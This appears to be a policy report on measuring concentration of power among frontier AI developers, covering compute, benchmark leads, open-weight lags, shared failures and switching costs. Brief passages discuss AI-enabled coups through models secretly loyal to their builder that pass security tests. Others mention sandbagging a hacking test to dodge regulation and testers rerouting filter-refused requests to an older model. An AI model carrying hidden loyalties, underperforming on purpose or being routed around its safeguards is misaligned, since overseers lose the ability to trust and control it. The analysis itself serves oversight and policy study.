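A developer needs only a small share of the world's computing power to train a model that the law presumes to be risky. One-thousandth of the chips operating at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 16,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach the legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about nine days, yet their owner would add almost nothing to any concentration index. The holder of a large share may train no such model if it uses its chips to recommend videos.

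Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it had identified, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 50 times the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the threshold no longer separates frontier models from those well behind them. Better algorithms can also bring capable models below the threshold. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. The threshold also ignores compute used after training, for instance to run a model longer on each request.

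Shares adjust automatically to growth in total computing power, but they can hide growth in what each holder can do. If the world's compute triples in a year and a developer's share falls from 2% to 1%, the developer still has 50% more compute than before. A regulator that wants to know which developers could train a dangerous model should look at absolute amounts and revise its threshold as methods improve. Shares are more useful for judging whether a few companies could outspend or cut off everyone else.

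## Measuring share of frontier capability

A developer's computing power is only a rough guide to how capable its models are. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers, test capability more directly. But their scores are hard to turn into a measure of concentration because developers don't divide up a fixed total of capability. When OpenAI sells more subscriptions, its rivals' share of subscriptions falls, but Google's model doesn't get worse when OpenAI's model gains five points on a test.

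### The two main indices

Most public rankings combine many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then estimates each model's capability from its scores and the difficulty of the benchmarks. The index can therefore compare models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as each has at least four results.

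*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026 with 65 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. According to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also led Epoch AI's index. The order depends on the tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, although that model did badly in software engineering.

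A top-ranked model may still be unable to do a whole job. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Why shares of raw scores fail

Suppose four developers' best models score 65, 60, 55 and 44. The scores add up to 224, so an analyst who treats them like sales gets shares of about 29%, 27%, 25% and 20%, and an HHI of about 2,548. That is close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would give, even though the highest and lowest scores are 21 points apart.

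The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the testers added 100 points to every score, the HHI would fall to 2,506, and if they subtracted 40, it would rise to 3,091. Neither change would alter the gaps between the models.

Epoch AI describes its scale as arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers. Differences on such a scale are meaningful but ratios aren't, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Artificial Analysis's scores look like percentages, but 15% of the total comes from a rating based partly on head-to-head comparisons of models' work. The company subtracts 500 from that rating and divides by 2,000. Without the subtraction, nearly every model's total would rise by 3.75 points.

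Converting the scores to a more natural unit can substantially change measured concentration. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. At that rate, the models of a developer 8 points ahead of its rival could complete tasks about three times as long. If two developers score 166 and 158, their shares of total points are almost equal and the HHI is 5,003. Measured by task length, their shares are about 75% and 25%, and the HHI is about 6,250.

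Tests also saturate. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer separate them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best score by early December 2026 was 97%, and Google's leading model of November 2025 had already scored 93%. On Epoch AI's overall index, the Google model has 153 points and the best model has 173, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, Epoch AI's page comparing that model with others.

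Testers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which lowers the scores of models that haven't changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index and 50 on version 4.3, introduced in September 2026.

### Counting the developers near the top

An analyst can set a minimum score and give every developer that meets it an equal share, instead of dividing shares in proportion to points. In the example with scores of 65, 60, 55 and 44, a minimum of 60 includes two developers and gives an HHI of 5,000. A minimum of 50 includes three and gives 3,333, and a minimum of 40 includes all four and gives 2,500. Lowering the minimum from 60 to 40 therefore halves the HHI, even though the models' scores are the same.

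The choice of cutoff also affects the HHI when real scores are used. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Meta's best model scored 48. If every developer within the cutoff received an equal share, a cutoff of four points below the top score would include two developers and give an HHI of 5,000, while a cutoff of five points would add Meta and lower the HHI to 3,333.

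A fixed line also goes out of date when the tests change. In July, six developers had models above 50, which gives an HHI of 1,667. In September, only Anthropic and OpenAI did. An analyst who kept the line at 50 would have reported that concentration had tripled, even though much of the change came from the harder tests.

Weights that fall smoothly with distance avoid the jump at the line. A developer g points behind the leader could receive a weight of

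w = 2^(−g/h)

where h is the gap at which the weight halves. Adding 100 points to every score has no effect on these weights, because they depend only on the gaps. In the four-developer example, the HHI is about 4,040 if h is 5 points and about 3,030 if h is 10. The analyst still has to choose h, and could base it on evidence of how many customers accept a model that is 5 or 10 points worse.

A count for a single date can also miss a developer that is between releases. In early September 2026, Google's best released model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Fortune (2026). About eleven weeks later, Google was third. It had been one of the largest users of AI chips throughout. A count of every developer that came near the top at any time in the past year would have included Google.

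### Leads in months

A lead in months is easier to interpret than a lead in points, and an analyst can compare it across indices with different scales. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition for open-weight models:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − first date on which a closed model had scored at least as high

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model was at 60.

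Epoch AI allowed for errors in the scores. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the earlier leader's. The average gap in scores was 8 points.

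Converting those 8 points to months requires an assumption about the speed of progress. Epoch AI calculated that, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year. At that speed, 8 points is nearly seven months. But between November 2025 and early December 2026, the best score rose by about 20 points, and at that speed 8 points is about five months. When progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of points behind has a shorter lag in months.

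Estimates of the open-weight lag also differ by field.

| Test | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

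AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a range because GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3, so the two sources together don't show a clear trend. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

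Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI also thinks that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. An authority should therefore give more weight to private benchmarks when it estimates how long a leading developer will have a capability to itself.

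All these figures are backward-looking. Suppose a leader reached 150 points in January and 160 in July, when its follower reached 150. The measured lag in July is six months. If the follower is improving twice as fast as the leader did, it will reach 160 in October, so the leader will have been alone at that level for only three months.

### Time in first place

An analyst can also record how long each developer has held first place. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models then led in turn until June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, which Epoch AI credits to OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

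A developer can hold first place for a long time even if each of its models leads only briefly. OpenAI made five of the six models that led for longest, and those five held first place for 665 of the roughly 1,190 days up to mid-June 2026. If time in first place is treated as market share, OpenAI's share was at least 56%, which would contribute more than 3,100 points to an HHI. But over half of those 665 days come from GPT-4's year in first place, before rivals had caught up, so the share is a poor guide to 2026. Counting only the past twelve months would be more informative.

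First place can also depend on a negligible difference. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In another edition of the index covering the same month, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds results, so the leader can change without a new model release. Both models' scores had an error range of about 158 to 170, so it is safer to record a tie.

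### Tasks that only one developer's model can do

The model with the highest average score seldom leads on every test. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was four points ahead on Artificial Analysis's index but first in only six of its ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The share of tests a model leads is easy to calculate, but developers can manipulate it through their choice of tests. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Another developer would presumably have chosen different benchmarks.

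A better measure of dependence on one developer is the number of tasks that only its model can do. Suppose A's model completes 70 of 100 tasks and B's completes 65, with 60 in common. Their scores are close, but only A's model can do 10 of the tasks and only B's can do 5. Anyone who needs one of A's 10 has a single supplier. If a third developer releases a model that can do 9 of them, A's count falls to 1. The count responds to new competitors, as a measure of concentration should, and doesn't depend on where a scoring scale starts.

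Measuring share of frontier capability requires a definition of being able to do a task. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That may be enough for someone trying to break into a computer, who can see at once whether an attempt has worked, but it is much less useful to a lawyer who would have to check ten drafts. An authority would also need results for each task, and public rankings mostly show only totals.

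### The OECD's frontier of price and performance

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2025 working paper by André and colleagues, introduced the OECD's "AI Economic Frontier", the set of models with the best performance at each price. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both at least as good and at least as cheap. Each month, the OECD finds the cheapest text model at each level of quality. It measures quality with an Artificial Analysis index of common benchmarks and collects list prices per token from the websites of 51 cloud providers (OECD, *AIKoD data*).

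The number of developers on the frontier rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2026, including both large technology companies and specialised newcomers. The OECD interprets the increase as a sign of competitive pressure, but it doesn't mean that all eight can build a model as good as the best.

| Developer | Score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | $20.00 | Yes |
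| B | 64 | $25.00 | No, because A is better and cheaper |
| C | 50 | $2.00 | Yes |
| D | 44 | $0.50 | Yes |
| E | 30 | $0.10 | Yes |

Four developers are on the frontier, but three score far below the leader. The count excludes B, which is one point behind the leader. In a similar case in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked second on the index, and cost less than half as much to run through the tests. On those costs, Claude Opus 4.6 would not have been on the frontier.

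A developer can be near the top and also on the frontier. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 within three, each at roughly a third of its cost per task. Customers with money to spend therefore had real alternatives to the leader. To check whether such customers have alternatives, an authority should look only at the expensive end of the OECD's curve. The rest of the curve shows how much choice the many customers who don't need the best model have.

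The OECD's use of price per token also affects which models qualify for the frontier, because price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. O'Shei reports that it generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model in Artificial Analysis's tests, so an average task cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. A frontier based on the cost of a finished task could therefore include different models.

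### A lead in one dangerous field

An overall score can hide which developer leads in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

The problem is worse for dangerous skills, because the general rankings give them little or no weight. None of the nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's index is devoted to cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the company added a hacking test with 5% of the weight, and a new model raised the score on it from 20% to 80%, the model's total would rise by 3 points. That is no more than the difference between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a reader of the ranking could not tell a large gain in hacking ability from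 a routine update.

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Epoch AI's analysis, quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*, put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the past trend in writing exploits, which are programs that use a security flaw to attack a system. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic's project to find them had probably come with a surge in spending. A comparison of capability therefore has to give each model the same budget.

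An authority concerned with a particular danger should measure the lead on an index specific to that danger, such as Epoch AI's cyber index, which includes benchmarks missing from its general one. A model that lags on such an index can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber, yet before users had received the updates, Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

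### Models missing from the rankings

Public indices mainly cover models that outsiders can test, which may not include a developer's best. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. Google had expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but was still testing it in early September, when its released models were well down the ranking. Epoch AI also lists AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics research, as unreleased and gives it no overall score.

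Counting internal models can greatly change a measured lead. Suppose developer A's released model scores 165 and its internal model scores 172, while developer B's score 163 and 164. The lead between their released models is 2 points, which is under two months at 14 points a year. The lead between their internal models is 8 points, or nearly seven months. If B had the stronger internal model instead, the public ranking would put the two developers in the wrong order. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the open-weight lag is probably too low because leading developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best models.

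Selective access also makes share harder to measure. If developer A lets 40 companies use its internal model, those companies have a capability that everyone else lacks, but only A can withdraw it. An authority would need to record both who can use a model and who controls that use, much as it would distinguish between the user and the owner of a rented chip.

A ranking can also include models that customers can't use. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, it was unavailable because of a US government directive, according to ProPakistani. Its score still showed what Anthropic could build. When a safety filter stopped Fable 5 from answering, testers could pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. The published score therefore reflects both models. It is the right score for a customer, but it may understate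 what Anthropic's own staff could do without the filter.

### What developers would have to disclose

To measure the hidden part of a developer's lead, an authority would need each new model's scores and the date the developer's staff began using it. Without the date, the authority can't tell whether a model released in September is one month old or six. The duty to report should start with internal use, because a developer can postpone a release indefinitely. It could apply only to models that score higher than anything the developer has already released, so that the developer doesn't have to report every experiment.

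The scores would have to be comparable across developers. An outside tester such as AISI could run the same private benchmarks on every developer's strongest model, with the same limits on tokens and time, and report results separately for each dangerous field. The tester would need access to each model with and without its safety filters. Results for each task, including how often each model succeeds over repeated attempts, would let the tester count the tasks that only one developer's model can do.

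For restricted models, the developer would also have to report which organisations have access, since when, for what purposes and on what terms it can end that access. Much of this is commercially sensitive, and precise results on weapons or hacking could help attackers. Developers could therefore give the details to the authority in confidence. The authority could publish the leader's advantage as a range, such as three to six months, without naming the model or the tasks used to measure it.

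## Choosing measures for power that matters to safety

Even an authority that knew every developer's internal lead, computing power and revenue would have to choose which measure to focus on, and the choice depends on the danger. A developer can cut off a hospital that uses its model even if other developers have better ones. An internal lead matters more for cyberattacks, because a developer can attack computers with a model that nobody else has, even without any customers.

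### A procedure for choosing

The authority first has to define the danger precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. "One company disables another country's power grid" is precise enough, unlike "too much power in too few hands". The authority then asks what an organisation would need to cause that harm, and looks for a quantity that tracks how much of it an organisation has. Before relying on this measure, the authority should check that it can observe the quantity in time to act, and that companies can't easily change the figure without changing their power.

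A measure is more useful if it tracks something the danger requires. Running ten million AI workers takes a great many chips, so a developer with few chips doesn't pose that danger, whatever its intentions. A developer with many chips may put them all to harmless uses, so the authority can use a high figure only to decide where to look more closely.

Quantities that change faster need fresher data. If developers report each quarter's figures two months after the quarter ends, the newest available figures are always between two and five months old. That is recent enough for tracking chips, which take a long time to buy and install, but far too old for tracking capability, because the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted only about seven weeks.

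Companies will also adapt to any figure that has legal consequences. A developer could move chips to an affiliate, sell one model under two names or train a model to do badly on a hacking test. Figures are harder to manipulate when someone else keeps a separate record. For example, an electricity supplier knows roughly how much power a data centre draws, and a customer may be able to check its logs to see which model answered its requests.

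For four dangers that come up often in debates about AI, the procedure gives these results.

| Danger | What it requires | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation uses an ability that others lack | A model well ahead of all others, released or not | Capability lead, internal models included |
| One organisation commands a very large AI workforce | Chips it can direct and models that obey it | Compute under its control |
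| Many institutions fail together | A shared model with a serious flaw | Share of important decisions that run on one model |
| A supplier withdraws access | Customers who can't replace the model quickly | Time and cost of switching |

### An ability that nobody else has

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. One route is exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or cyberattack. Selling access to the model would only weaken the group's position.

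A capability lead tracks this danger, but an authority has to compare the lead with the time an attack would take. A rough rule is

time without a defence = lead + time defenders need once they catch up − time the attacker needs to prepare

Suppose a developer's internal model can break into most banks, and preparing an attack that does lasting damage takes four months. Once the banks have an equally good model, they need three months to find and repair their own flaws. The banks are then exposed for one month if the developer is two months ahead, and for eight months if it is nine months ahead.

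The lead reflects only the danger that one organisation acts alone. If five developers can design a dangerous virus, the lead is zero, but the danger is probably greater than if only one could, since any of the five could misuse the ability or lose control of it. An authority worried about such a virus should count the organisations that can design one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are also more worried about individuals than about companies. A developer with thousands of employees may let only a handful use its best internal model, and a capability lead calculated for the whole company does not show this. The authority could ask how many people can use the model without a colleague's approval, and whether anyone else can read the logs.

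One proposed remedy is for developers to share frontier systems with several outside parties, but the choice of parties matters. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Vipra and Korinek thought might give those companies an unfair advantage over their competitors. Such early access shortens a developer's exclusive lead, but a language-learning company like Duolingo can't use it to defend critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

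### A workforce that obeys one holder

People who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The number of AI systems a leader could run depends on how much computing power the leader can direct.

A hypothetical developer controls a million chips, each producing 1,000 tokens per second across all the copies of a model that it runs. If one AI worker needs 50 tokens per second, the developer can run 20 million workers at once. Because they work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they replace about 84 million full-time employees. This assumes that the model can do the jobs unaided, which chip counts don't measure.

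For this danger, the authority should assign chips to whoever can decide what they run, rather than to whoever owns them. A developer's count should include chips that now serve customers if the developer could redirect them.

It is harder to tell who has control if a model has a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the person who had them built that way. A developer whose model was secretly loyal to it would control every chip running that model, including its customers' and the army's. Suppose the developer directly controls 10% of the world's compute but its models run on 50%. Its share should be counted as 10% if the models obey their operators and 50% if they secretly obey the developer. Only inspecting the models could show which figure applies.

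The commander may also be a president or a general. A defence ministry that runs a licensed model on its own chips won't appear in any ranking of AI companies, so an authority needs to count government deployments too.

### Many institutions that fail together

Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with systems built on the same model. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, give the example of a job applicant who meets the same bias at every employer. Vipra and Korinek extend the idea to whole economies. If companies adapt one model for advertising, design, customer service and manufacturing, a single error can affect all of those activities, and so can an attacker who has tampered with the model's training data.

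Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in five. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten million. If they use the same model and it always makes the same errors, all ten will reject the same one in five. Each employer's own error rate is 20% in both cases, so nobody inside any one of them would necessarily notice the difference.

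Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, both would wrongly reject the same applicant 4% of the time by chance. If both actually do so 10% of the time, the ratio is 2.5. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made such shared failures more common, while the results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how each user had adapted it. The share of decisions that run on one model can therefore exaggerate the danger if users adapt the model in very different ways.

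It can also understate the danger, because different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Toups and colleagues (2023) found something similar in commercial systems for text, images and speech, where some people were misclassified by every available product. Improvements to one product mostly helped people whom another product already classified correctly.

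An authority could allow for this by extending the HHI:

shared-failure index = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ × sₖ × rⱼₖ

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the percentages of decisions that run on models j and k, and r measures how closely their errors coincide, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Four models with 25% of decisions each have an ordinary HHI of 2,500. If r is 0.5 for every pair of different models, the extended index is 6,250, and the four models offer about as much protection as 1.6 unrelated ones. A new competitor that trains on the same data and copies the leader's answers would add little protection.

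Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if any one of them would decide more accurately by using it alone. An employer choosing for itself has no reason to consider this effect on the group.

Regulators can't calculate shares of decisions from sales figures, because a bank may not know which model its software supplier uses. Bank and hospital regulators could require these institutions to find out and report the model, its version and its host. The version matters because a developer can change a model for all its customers overnight. Regulators would also have to weight decisions by their consequences, since a million spam checks matter less than a thousand refused loans.

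### The time it takes to leave

Vipra and Korinek point out that a developer can withdraw its model from any customer, and may want to once it starts competing with that customer. Businesses built on the model might not survive losing it. A government can also order a developer to cut off access. MLex (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to block access to its technology. The European Commission responded that such controls should treat countries fairly, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). That month Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Europe's dependence on "a handful of private actors" increasingly a matter of sovereignty.

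How badly a customer would suffer depends on how long it needs to replace the model:

loss = daily loss × (days to switch − days of notice) + cost of moving

If a developer gives more notice than a customer needs to switch, the customer loses only the cost of moving. Suppose a hospital group would lose €200,000 a day without its model, needs 60 days to get a replacement working safely and would spend €3 million on the change. A sudden withdrawal would cost it €15 million, and 30 days' notice would reduce that to €9 million. A marketing firm buys ten times as many tokens from the same developer and brings it ten times as much revenue, but could switch in a day at a loss of €50,000. The hospital group therefore has 300 times as much to lose from a sudden withdrawal.

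The developer can benefit from this without withdrawing anything. The hospital group would rationally accept a large price rise or non-price conditions to avoid losing €15 million.

Estimates of how long a single customer would take to switch are too optimistic if everyone has to leave at once. Rival suppliers may be short of chips, and the hospital group could then wait far longer than 60 days. An open-weight model running on the group's own computers would be a better fallback, though it would slowly fall behind newer models.

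A contract with a second supplier is weak evidence that a customer can switch if the customer has never used that supplier. Regulators could ask essential services to run on their fallback for a day each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. This would measure switching time directly and be difficult to fake.

### Four developers, several rankings

The measures can diverge widely, as in a hypothetical industry with four developers. Developer A has the most popular chatbot. B sells little and uses most of its chips for research. C supplies a cheap model that banks and insurers use for routine decisions. D has few customers, but they are water and electricity companies that have built their control systems around its model.

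| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of compute under control | 20% | 45% | 20% | 15% |
| Best released model, in points | 160 | 158 | 157 | 150 |
| Best internal model, in points | 162 | 172 | 159 | 151 |
| Share of important decisions | 25% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Customers' typical switching time | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 18 months |

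The HHI for revenue is 4,150, and a competition authority would naturally look at A. The HHI for compute is lower, at 3,050, and B has the largest share. An official who compared only the two indices would think compute was the lesser problem and might never ask who held it.

A public ranking of models would also put A first, about seven weeks ahead of B if the frontier advances by 14 points a year. Ranked by internal models, however, B is more than eight months ahead. B is therefore the main concern for unilateral use and command of a large workforce, even though it earns a quarter as much as A. C is the main concern for simultaneous failures, and D for withdrawal of access.

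Officials often want a single score. Averaging the three rows of shares (revenue, compute and decisions) gives A 35%, C 32%, B 22% and D 12%. B comes third, although it has the most compute and the best model. The HHI of these averages is about 2,830, lower than the index for revenue, compute or decisions alone, because averaging dilutes each developer's high share in one row with its low shares in the others. Switching time isn't a share, so the average omits D's hold over the water companies.

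Different weights would not solve the problem. In a score based only on revenue and compute, B overtakes A once compute's weight exceeds 64%. An official who gave compute a weight of 60% would investigate A, while one who gave it 70% would investigate B, and neither would have evidence for the choice.

A remedy based on the wrong measure would also fail to reduce the power that matters to safety. Splitting A into two equal companies would reduce the revenue HHI from 4,150 to 2,350, but B would keep its chips and its internal model. If B then rented half of C's chips, it would control 55% of all compute. The revenue HHI would not change, and the deal might not count as a merger.

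### Does concentration raise or lower the risk?

People disagree about whether a high figure is bad, even when the measure is right. Vipra and Korinek warn that competing developers may skimp on safety research and release models before society can put safeguards in place. On this view, a single responsible developer would be better than a race, and a few developers are easier to monitor than many. A monopolist also tends to sell less at a higher price, which normally harms society but could benefit it if the product is harmful.

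They also see dangers in concentration. Monopoly profits can pay for faster progress towards more powerful models, and a dominant developer can use its buying power to secure scarce chips and researchers. It also has more to gain from lobbying and may weaken the regulators meant to supervise it. They doubt that a market leader pursuing profit would keep its promises to put safety first.

Whether having fewer developers makes a catastrophic accident less likely depends on how risky each remaining developer is, which a count of developers doesn't measure. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing such an accident in a given period. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.6%, so replacing them with a single developer is safer only if that developer's own risk is lower than that. Its risk might be 1%, because it has time to test, or 15%, because it moves faster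 and no rival exposes its mistakes.

A capability lead can both reduce and increase risk. In the four-firm example, B could spend six months testing its internal model and probably still be first to release one that good. If A were only seven weeks behind, B would lose its lead by testing for that long. But during those extra months, B could also use an ability that nobody else has. A long lead makes the world safer only if B spends the time on testing, and outsiders would need access to the model to verify that.

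These arguments became a political dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry had to slow down, and asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). Days later the president of the European Commission also called for slower development (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). But her competition commissioner, Ribera, said that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

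Rivalry plausibly reduces some of the risks. A close competitor shortens the time in which only one developer has a particular ability, and it gives customers an alternative if their supplier withdraws. Rivalry helps against simultaneous failures only if the rivals' models make different mistakes. It does nothing to stop developers from cutting corners to stay ahead, and may encourage them to do so. Ribera and Amodei can therefore both be right about the dangers each has in mind.

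American officials have mostly sided with competition. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said in March that concentration did not seem to be a problem because the country had at least five frontier developers, whose models overtook one another every week. He called this "a blessing" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Someone worried about a race between developers would cite the same overtaking as evidence of danger.

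Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the idea as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

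The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown can favour whoever is ahead. If all four developers in the example halved their pace, their shares of revenue and compute might not change, but B's 10-point internal lead would last 17 months instead of more than eight. An agreement to slow down would need to cover internal models, and perhaps require the leader to slow down more than the rest.

Cooperation can also take milder forms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that US antitrust policy could accommodate them without giving up its core principles. Joint testing seems much easier to defend than a joint limit on development, because developers can test one another's models for dangerous flaws without agreeing on prices or release dates. The Justice Department's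 antitrust chief said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

### Keeping competition law to market power

There is a good case against asking competition authorities to weigh compute, capability and dependence as well as revenue share, even though revenue share is a poor guide to these dangers. Courts have spent decades working out what counts as harm to price, quality and choice, but nothing comparable exists for the risk of a coup. Safety arguments can also be made for both sides, so an authority could use them to justify approving or blocking almost any merger between developers.

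The choice between more innovation and less danger is also political. In a speech in Berlin in March 2026, published in extracts by the European Commission, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". Competition officials have no mandate to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for cheaper software.

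Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, objects that regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain have investigated AI markets and considered pre-emptive measures before anyone could identify significant harm to competition. This objection is strong against early action on prices, which an authority can still correct later, but weaker against early action on irreversible dangers, where proof of harm would come too late. That difference is a reason to put the two under separate laws with separate standards of proof.

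The usual competition remedies are also poorly suited to this kind of power. A competition authority can break up a company or make it open its technology to rivals. Forcing B to share its internal model would end its lead, but would also give three more companies a model that might be able to attack power grids. A safety regulator could instead require tests, secure storage and limits on who may use the model.

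Vipra and Korinek recommend that antitrust authorities keep the market open to new entrants while other regulators hold developers to high safety standards, much as they supervise public utilities. They would use break-ups only as a last resort. One form of break-up would bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or in businesses such as search.

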